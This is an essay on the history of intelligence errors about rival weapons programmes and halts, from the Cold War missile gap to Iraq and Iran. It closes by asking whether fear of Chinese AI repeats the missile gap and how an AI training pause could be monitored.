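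Even the lower number relied partly on a mistake. The agencies thought that missile sites at Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural, in northern Russia, had been operational since about January 1960, and that the similar evidence on each site helped to confirm the other. The Soviets were building a missile base at Plesetsk, but they had abandoned construction at Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

### What each service had to gain

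In the February 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers by mid-1961, the bottom of the agreed range, while the Air Force expected 185. All the agencies thought that more than 200 was unlikely. In a popular account, Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy predicted only 50 missiles in that estimate, but that figure comes from the August 1960 estimate, where the agencies' open disagreement led to 36 dissenting footnotes. By then the Air Force was predicting 700 ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA director preferred 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200, which was still more than twice the eventual number of launchers.

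Each service's forecast supported its case for funding. A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for more American bombers and missiles, most of which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from forecasts of a small Soviet force. Bomber forecasts followed the same pattern. In February 1960 the majority expected the Soviets to have 130 heavy bombers in mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army 75.

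This doesn't prove that anybody falsified an estimate. An officer who has spent his career preparing for a Soviet attack may sincerely believe one is coming. But some Air Force officers went well beyond the evidence. Kaplan describes briefings in which the intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Even Air Force Intelligence wouldn't go that far. In September 1961, when the majority estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961. One of its reasons, given in a dissent to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force, but that policy would have looked equally aggressive if Khrushchev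 had been bluffing.

The services' interests also made it harder to recognise a good estimate, because an analyst who discounted every interested party's estimate would have rejected the best one. In June 1961 the Army and Navy correctly thought the Soviets had only "a few" launchers. But few people at the CIA or in the Air Force had taken their estimates seriously, because the motive for giving low numbers seemed obvious. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

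The State Department's intelligence director, Roger Hilsman, had a different objection to the June 1961 estimate. He wanted the agencies to report the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the likely one. He put the maximum at 200 launchers but said a force half that size was definitely more likely. His argument was fair, since a president preparing to face a surprise attack needs to know what the evidence can't rule out. But when intelligence leaks, the maximum makes a better headline than the probable figure, and it may reach the public without the warning that a smaller force is more likely.

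### Khrushchev's boasts and the end of the gap

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev contributed to the Americans' error by bluffing about his missiles. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, Proctor and Inlow, two of the CIA's most careful analysts, accepted the claim as fact in a paper on Soviet statements. Strict Soviet secrecy made the bluff more effective because foreigners had no way to check his claim.

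In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, the colonel who was passing Soviet missile secrets to the West, contradicted the boasts. He had contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met his case officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. He was right about that too. According to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers by October 1963, many still under construction.

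Despite Penkovsky's report, the agencies kept their figure of 50 to 100 in the June 1961 estimate. A footnote describes clandestine reports that senior Soviet officers regarded claims of hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk". The footnote may well draw on Penkovsky, although it names no source. The agencies had some reason to be cautious, because one man's report could be mistaken or planted, and the first satellite photographs covered only part of the regions best suited to ICBMs.

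The U-2 might have found some of the bases a year earlier. President Dwight Eisenhower had stopped its flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out on a route that included suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which later proved real. Soviet air defences shot him down before he reached them, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

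Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, replaced the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. By September 1961 the agencies had positively identified three ICBM complexes and ruled out many other places on their list.

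Analysts also used the photographs to identify which missile the bases were for. The launch pads at the three complexes resembled a new pair at Tyuratam, which the analysts concluded was for a smaller missile that the Soviets had begun testing that year. The complexes were still under construction, half of the first tests of new vehicles had failed, and the agencies didn't expect the missile to be ready until late 1962. Analysts could therefore explain why the Soviets had so few missiles ready to fire despite the large programme under way.

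Bird and Bird, who edited the CIA collection, write that the real task had been to prove a negative, that the Soviets had no widespread deployment. Penkovsky and Corona each supplied only part of the proof. Penkovsky gave the analysts a reason to consider a much smaller force, Corona's satellites let them search for a larger one, and the test failures explained the delay.

### Leaks, Kennedy and the American build-up

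The public argument began well before the estimates fell. In July 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, told Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. His source was Thomas Lanphier, a retired Air Force colonel who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile. Dulles ordered an investigation, which found no evidence of more than six Soviet ICBM tests. The investigators suggested that Lanphier's contacts had counted tests of shorter-range missiles too.

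Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction, though. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so the Soviets couldn't have done only six and still be about to deploy 100 missiles. He concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the mistake was in the deployment forecast.

Eisenhower had already asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. But he couldn't tell Symington or other senators about the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, so to them he seemed to be dismissing a serious threat without giving reasons. Even the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received mostly Air Force figures. To be cautious, its analysts checked whether their conclusions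 held if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 ICBMs. They didn't know that the Army and Navy had come to expect about 50.

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap and that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The new method was better, but it came at the start of an election year and made the threat look smaller just when the administration needed it to. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened the hearing with Dulles by promising to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the new figures also reflected better evidence.

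John F. Kennedy was among the senators who supported the Air Force's warnings, and the missile gap became an issue in his presidential campaign. Less is known about what officials told him in person than about the official estimates. According to Stoertz, the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 was still substantially unchanged when Kennedy won the election in November. American plans from 1957 had provided for 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Comparing those figures would have given a candidate good grounds for believing in a gap, whether or not Kennedy privately doubted it.

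As president, Kennedy received a less certain answer. Kent wrote his note for briefings to Congress and others less than four weeks after the inauguration. In it he admitted that the agencies didn't know how many ICBMs the Soviets had. In June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and on 21 September it fell to 10 to 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped spread the fear of a gap, leaked the new estimate in the Washington Post. In 1963 Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a history of the episode.

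Bird and Bird write that the real gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. They also write that the United States simultaneously began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. People still disagree about whether fear of a gap caused this build-up or gave the Air Force a pretext for weapons it already wanted.

Stoertz thinks the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. He blames the shock of the Soviet tests and Sputnik, and public comparisons between predicted Soviet forces and planned American ones. Sputnik supports his view, since it was a real Soviet achievement and came two months before the December 1957 estimate. Many who demanded more missiles also seem to have been sincere. Symington and most RAND analysts had seen only the higher numbers.

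Kaplan makes a good case that the Air Force was less sincere. After studies found that a Soviet missile attack could destroy its bombers on the ground, it accepted remedies that would bring it more or newer aircraft, such as keeping some bombers in the air at all times. It refused to put bombers in hardened underground shelters. Officers said the shelters would be too expensive, perhaps more than $10 billion, and might not protect the planes from radiation. Kaplan thinks the Air Force really refused because shelters would have weakened the case for programmes that enlarged its budget.

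Kaplan is probably right about the Air Force, which had wanted a large missile programme in any case. But it needed Congress to pay for the missiles, and the forecasts helped persuade people who had no stake in its budget.

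## When did intelligence miss a programme, or fail to see that one had stopped?

American intelligence agencies have sometimes underestimated a rival's strength, although many American critics of defence spending came to believe after the missile gap that the agencies always exaggerate it. The first Soviet atomic bomb surprised the agencies in 1949, and they underestimated a rival again in the later 1960s. At other times they took years to notice that a rival had stopped a weapons programme, which would be an especially awkward mistake during a pause.

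### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Analysts repeated that date in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test (Burr 2009, introduction to the declassified documents).

The forecasts had become worse as the analysts worked on them. In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by December 1947 they thought it doubtful that the Soviets could have one before 1953. The main reason was their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons in reserve.

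Evidence against this came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that such a large quantity could have had no other use. The Soviets could have used it to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would have exhausted their estimated uranium supply in less than four years.

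In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the reserves couldn't support such a large project, and that the project must be going badly. They could have concluded instead that they had underestimated the reserves. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. Later that year a source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a Soviet uranium plant, but the CIA still moved its forecast to a later date.

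Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, may have been unused to relying on reports from spies. They also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project, although the Soviets had help from espionage and German scientists, and knew that a bomb could work. The Soviet bomb also got little attention. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but devoted none of them to it.

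By the summer of 1949 the analysts had excellent evidence about the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or graphite to slow its neutrons. In a cover note to the estimate of 1 July, a State Department official reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets used only heavy water, they couldn't make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had heard "not even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, though he didn't rule it out. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The lack of rumours should have carried very little weight, because the Soviet Union was so secretive.

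The United States learned of the test only because the Air Force had begun routine flights to collect radioactive particles, part of a detection network that was operating by that spring. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up debris. This was the network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Such a sensitive network was useful because scientists could check each alert before anybody accused the Soviet Union. They collected more air, sent samples to several laboratories and consulted the British before President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

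Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told Congress that his agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". That was fair only for the agency's earliest possible date, mid-1950, which was about ten months too late. The date it considered most probable was nearly four years too late.

### The missile build-up of the later 1960s

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Wohlstetter tested the belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He took 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the annual statements of American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1971. Each prediction had a low and a high figure. Compared with later counts, the midpoint was too high in only two predictions, and even the high figure was too low in 42.

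For ICBMs, the midpoint of the American forecasts averaged 67 per cent of the number the Soviets eventually had. Wohlstetter argued that this made the forecasts look better than they were, because the totals included launchers that already existed or were visibly under construction. Suppose the Soviets had built or begun 600 launchers, an American official predicted a total of 800, and the Soviets reached 1,200. He would have predicted two-thirds of the total, but only 200 of the 600 new launchers, or one-third. Wohlstetter found roughly the same fraction when he counted only new ICBM launchers.

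The analysts were much better at counting ICBM launchers than at forecasting how many more the Soviet leaders would order, because they could see a silo once builders had begun it. When they predicted only how many of the launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date, their estimates were on average 3 per cent too low.

American intelligence agencies had reasons to expect Soviet restraint. In March 1963 they found no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). The Soviet ICBM force then levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. By October 1967 it had reached 720, and by 1971 it had passed 1,400. The agencies may well have been right about Soviet intentions in 1963, since Khrushchev,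 who had tried to hold down military spending, lost power the next year. But American officials kept forecasting restraint after the build-up had begun. Wohlstetter thinks they assumed that Soviet leaders, like many American strategists, wanted only enough missiles to destroy a few cities.

Some observers thought the build-up was ending. Wohlstetter collected American and British press reports from 1969 to 1972 in which reporters and unnamed officials described Soviet missile programmes as "levelling off", "petering out" or "grinding to a halt". The Soviets had paused work on launchers for one type of missile, perhaps because of winter weather or because a better missile was nearly ready. The agencies had been more careful about a similar break in 1962. In an estimate that the Office of the Historian has published, they attributed it mainly to technical problems and didn't treat it as a change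 of policy.

During the debate over a later arms treaty, SALT II, a piece in the *New York Review of Books* replied directly to this kind of argument. It held that American experts had usually overestimated the danger and that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the "worst case". Wohlstetter's figures contradict this for missile numbers in the 1960s, but the piece's best example, missile defence, is a good one. For years American officials feared a vast defence system that the Soviets never built. In their 1963 estimate, the agencies both underestimated and overestimated Soviet plans, expecting few new ICBMs and thinking that missile defence might become the largest new Soviet programme.

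Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, replied to Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing his numbers. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), an account by his grandson, explains that the elder Warnke thought a lead in nuclear weapons was useless. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes, then show further restraint if Moscow froze its own build-up. Small errors in estimates matter less under this view, because a country that doesn't need a lead can tolerate a rival's hidden missiles. But the United States would still have had to see whether Moscow had responded, and press reports of those years show how easily observers could mistake a slowdown caused by winter weather for a freeze.

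Wohlstetter's sample is also weaker than it looks. He began it in 1962, just after the agencies had corrected their inflated missile forecasts, and many of the 51 predictions concern the same build-up, so they are closer to a handful of independent errors. Still, the CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* supports his main finding. It concludes that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had previously overestimated them, though the later error was much smaller relative to the force, which had grown large by then.

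### Biological weapons behind a treaty

The failure to spot the Soviet biological weapons programme was as serious as the one over the missile silos. The failure lasted far longer because the silos were visible, while outsiders could find very little to count in the weapons programme.

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Washington, Moscow and other governments then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its own programme at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet programme became the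 largest and most sophisticated that any country has had.

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons, so a satellite photograph of the building could not show what the scientists inside were doing.

Western governments did suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, and the CIA blamed biological weapons research. The Kremlin denied this and blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The CIA was right about the cause, but it couldn't work out the size of the programme from one accident.

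Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the treaty was signed. He confirmed British suspicions with details of his institute's experiments, according to The Spectator (1993). Even after his defection, Soviet leaders rejected British and American protests while they discussed the cover-up among themselves, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

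The Soviet Union, which was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, seems to have failed to recognise that the United States had stopped its own programme. The United States had announced the decision publicly and destroyed its stocks, but Soviet officials reportedly didn't believe it would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons, and regarded the convention as worthless.

### Halts that nobody recognised

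American scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb, because Germany had begun atomic research before the United States and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But by late 1942 the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. The Atomic Heritage Foundation explains that they kept some research going but never expanded it into an industrial programme like the American Manhattan Project.

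The Allies sent a team of scientists and soldiers, the Alsos mission, behind the advancing armies to find out the state of Germany's atomic programme. In November 1944, the team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Allies had taken about two years to learn what the Germans had decided, and had to occupy the laboratory to do so.

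The Manhattan Project continued, and the Americans tested their first bomb eight months later. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by then the United States had spent enormous sums on it and was still fighting Japan. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left once he understood there was no German bomb to race against. Some people have continued to believe in a German bomb. In his otherwise careful article, Steury writes that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, which is the opposite of what Goudsmit found.

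In Iraq the mistake lasted longer and had much worse consequences. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, and had given up biological weapons by about 1996. The agencies' judgement was therefore six to 11 years out of date, depending on the weapon.

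The agencies had little direct evidence for the 2002 judgement. They thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets, as experts at the Department of Energy had suspected. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. UN inspectors had left in 1998, so for four years nobody could check such reports on the ground.

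Iraq had also made its halt hard to prove. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records. When Iraqi officials later said that the weapons were gone, inspectors couldn't account for all of them, and analysts took the missing items as evidence of a hidden stockpile. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and truthfully told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but his report was hard to recognise as true because Iraq had lied so often.

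The analysts also remembered that after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found a much larger Iraqi nuclear programme than American agencies had expected. Having missed that programme, the agencies were readier to believe in one that no longer existed. Wohlstetter describes a similar swing in 1957, when the first Soviet ICBM test came earlier than the agencies had expected and they reacted by predicting far too many missiles.

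### What changed the judgement on Iran

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), which gave the main findings of a new National Intelligence Estimate, stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. The agencies had moderate confidence that Iran hadn't restarted it by mid-2007. They took four years to recognise the halt, but this time they did so without an invasion.

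In a footnote, the agencies defined the "nuclear weapons program" that had stopped as designing and building a weapon, and secret work on converting and enriching uranium. They excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which continued. Producing fissile material is usually the slowest part of making a bomb, so Iran could keep getting closer to one during the halt. Many readers who saw only the estimate's first sentence thought Iran had stopped everything.

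The agencies didn't publish the evidence that changed their minds. Phillips (2008) criticised this omission in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. American newspapers soon reported, citing unnamed officials, that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officers, some of whom complained bitterly about the order to stop. Intercepted conversations seemed to support the notes, and the CIA had a separate team examine whether Iran had planted them. If these reports are right, the decisive evidence came from inside the programme. Satellites could photograph Iran's enrichment halls, but they couldn't have shown that engineers in an office had stopped designing weapons.

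The estimate had an immediate political effect. *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Goodman and Bowen, 2008) said that it removed any grounds for military action against the nuclear programme for the foreseeable future. Phillips complained that it had set back American efforts to contain Iran. The Federation of American Scientists praised the agencies for challenging the Bush administration's prejudices, which they had failed to do over Iraq. Donald Kerr, the deputy director of national intelligence, said the agencies published the findings because their understanding of Iran had changed.

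In the CIA's 2013 case study *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, Gregory Treverton of RAND finds this reaction ironic, because the agencies believed that Iran had stopped mainly under international pressure, yet their finding seemed to weaken the case for keeping up that pressure. He also thinks that the controversy over the first clause drew attention away from the other findings, including that Iran was at least keeping the option of building a weapon.

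Later evidence mostly supports the 2007 judgement. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards, with no credible sign of any after 2009. So the organised programme did stop, but the halt was less complete than the estimate's first sentence implied. The agencies' finding on enrichment looks weaker. According to the Acronym Institute's copy of the text, they thought that Iran probably hadn't restarted secret enrichment work by mid-2007. In 2009 Western governments revealed that Iran had been secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom.

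### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Germany, Iraq and Iran stopped without a reciprocal promise from their rivals. The closest precedent for a reciprocal pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept for almost three years without a treaty. Each government announced that it would stop and watched the others with its own instruments while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

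President Eisenhower had considered the idea as early as May 1954, partly to improve America's image. He told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to the National Security Archive. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, and nothing happened until 1958, when his science advisers gave him stronger arguments.

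Before the United States agreed to stop nuclear testing, it studied whether it could monitor a halt. The Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958), led by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported to the White House on this in March 1958. An appendix by Bethe and Harold Brown dealt with hiding tests underground, and another by the CIA dealt with how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons. A test in the atmosphere spreads debris that a plane can collect, as one did in 1949, but a small underground test may look like a minor earthquake.

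The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, but the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but he continued the suspension. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France had never joined the pause, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

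Nobody could prove during the moratorium that the Soviets weren't testing underground, and the intelligence agencies still couldn't after almost three years of monitoring. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), written a week after Soviet testing resumed, left open the possibility that the Soviets had tested secretly during the pause, in which case some of the new tests would exploit the results.

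On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. The United States therefore had about two days of clear warning, which came from the Soviet announcement.

In their September estimate, the agencies recalled that the Soviets had shown little interest in negotiating a test ban since early spring. This was an early sign, but a weak one, because a government can lose interest in a treaty without intending to test. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists on 10 July that they would resume testing, so a source at that meeting could have given Washington a proper warning at any time in the next seven weeks.

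In an earlier *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies also recognised that Soviet leaders faced technical and military pressure to resume testing. But they concluded that existing weapons probably met basic Soviet needs, so there was no "overriding requirement" for tests at the time. That was a reasonable view of Soviet needs, but after the tests began, the agencies called the same pressure a major factor in the decision to resume.

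Soviet analysts faced a similar problem in judging whether the United States would resume testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium. In 1961 the American agencies estimated how other countries would react if the United States resumed first, in *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (Office of the Historian, 1961). A Soviet spy who obtained that document could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the Americans were about to break the pause, when the agencies were only examining an option.

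The Soviets had prepared well enough to carry out more than 50 tests that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest nuclear explosion ever. On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests, but the United States didn't test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Time's *The Atom* describes the meeting at which American officials received an alarming assessment of Soviet gains, based largely on work by a committee under Bethe.

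American instruments could detect a return to atmospheric testing within days, and the agencies judged that the new tests were very unlikely to produce usable weapons within the next few months. But the instruments gave no warning of the decision to resume, and preparing for tests didn't violate a moratorium on testing. An AI developer could likewise assemble data and chips during a pause on large training runs, and start a run as soon as the pause ended.

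### Which programmes went with which error

Analysts made different errors about different kinds of programme, and size explains less of this than one might expect.

| Programme | Size | Distinct signature | Civilian cover | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1940s | Large | Only once tested | Little | Expected too late |
| Soviet ICBMs, later 1960s | Large | Strong, once builders started a silo | None | Forecasts too low |
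| Soviet biological weapons | Large | Weak | Strong | Missed for 17 years |
| German bomb effort | Small | Weak | Some | Halt unrecognised |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Ended | Weak | Strong | Halt unrecognised |
| Iranian weapons design | Small | Weak | Strong | Halt unrecognised |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | Large | Strong above ground, weak below | None | Little warning |

A large programme with a distinct physical signature is hard to hide for long. Analysts could count silos and collect fallout, so their worst errors about Soviet missiles and nuclear tests came from forecasting what Soviet leaders would decide. A programme's size made it much less easy to detect when it had no distinct signature. Biopreparat ran a very large Soviet biological weapons programme for more than 15 years, and outsiders learned its extent only when its managers defected.

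Civilian cover makes both a start and a stop hard to see. A vaccine laboratory that looks the same whether or not it makes weapons will also look the same after the weapons work ends. Iraq's former weapons scientists and factories could do civilian work, and suspicious analysts could see a hidden programme in almost any of it. All three unrecognised halts involved programmes with weak signatures, and in each case investigators needed captured papers, inside sources or access on the ground to find out that the programme had stopped.

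Building a data centre resembles digging a missile silo in these respects, since analysts can watch it from above, but training a model there is more like the work at Biopreparat, because the chips and the building also have an ordinary commercial use.

These cases can't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong. People remember them because the errors were large or led to a war, and hardly anybody writes about an agency that correctly reported that a rival had stopped. Ten known errors would mean an error rate of 50% if the agencies had judged 20 programmes, but only 1% if they had judged 1,000. Nobody has a full list of such judgements, and many are still secret. Wohlstetter's 51 predictions come closest to a systematic record, but they show how well officials forecast the size of a force, which is a different skill from telling whether a rival has broken a promise.

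## Is fear of Chinese AI a new missile gap?

Critics of the American AI race with China have revived the phrase "missile gap." In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) rejects the argument that China will win the race if American developers slow down, because he thinks it rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. An autumn essay in Foreign Policy, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval retells in Russian, opens with the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. Its author sees similar logic in Washington today and thinks Americans may be making a worse mistake by focusing on how good the best models are, while Beijing judges its success by how widely people use Chinese AI at home and abroad.

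Vagle's title is in effect an accusation of threat inflation, or presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence supports. The Foreign Policy essay is less reassuring about China. Developers downloaded Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times from Hugging Face, and within days one of them posted a version without its safeguards. Nobody can recall those copies, regardless of which country leads in AI.

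### The case for the comparison

China has much less computing power for AI than Americans fear. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that in October 2026 China had about a million H100-equivalents of its own chips and could reach almost another million in foreign data centres, while the United States had more than 30 million, though he called everyone's numbers hazy. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one, and ChinaTalk's fuller count of 2.8 million for China would make it about 11 to one. Even if China had twice the fuller count, the United States would have more than five times as much.

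These ratios don't translate directly into a lead, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. But they have done so partly by following American work, and would have less to follow if the Americans stopped.

Some of the alarm also began as salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that Altman had only been making a sales pitch. The Transformer article finds that Beijing has still made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which such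 a project would need.

The closest parallel with the 1950s is how Americans infer what a rival wants. At that time, analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need for a war and assumed they were building them. Transformer reports that under President Biden, many officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Anyone who believes this will naturally expect Chinese leaders to be racing to build AGI too, even without much evidence.

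### What testers can check

The comparison is much weaker for the models that China has already released. In 1961 no outsider could inspect a Soviet missile base, so analysts could keep estimating 50 to 100 launchers when there were only four. But anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model, so if an official claimed that it was better than the best American models, others could soon point to test scores that showed otherwise.

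The missile gap was a fear that the Soviets would be ahead, whereas people who warn about Chinese AI usually fear that China is close behind. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official now at Anthropic, speaks of a gap of six to nine months. He adds that once models become capable enough, even one that trails the frontier is a concern. That concern is reasonable, and measuring the lag can't settle it.

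People draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of China's lag. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down if safety requires it, accepts a lag of about six months and stresses how much China depends on American chips. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that such a lead is militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Sacks has since backed a slowdown and told AI executives to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission for one.

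Some critics of the race also go beyond the evidence. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the China threat nothing more than a performative manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese models that match American ones released only months earlier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the lead on benchmarks changes monthly. That may be true of companies, but according to the Foreign Policy essay, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

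Nobody can test how fast China would advance during an American pause. Any estimate is a forecast of decisions that Chinese leaders and companies haven't yet made, and the mistakes of 1957 were in forecasts of this kind.

### What DeepSeek R1 showed

American expectations have also erred in the other direction. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step and rivalled the best American models. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026). *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling R1's release AI's "Sputnik moment". Many people who had thought China was far behind decided that it had caught up.

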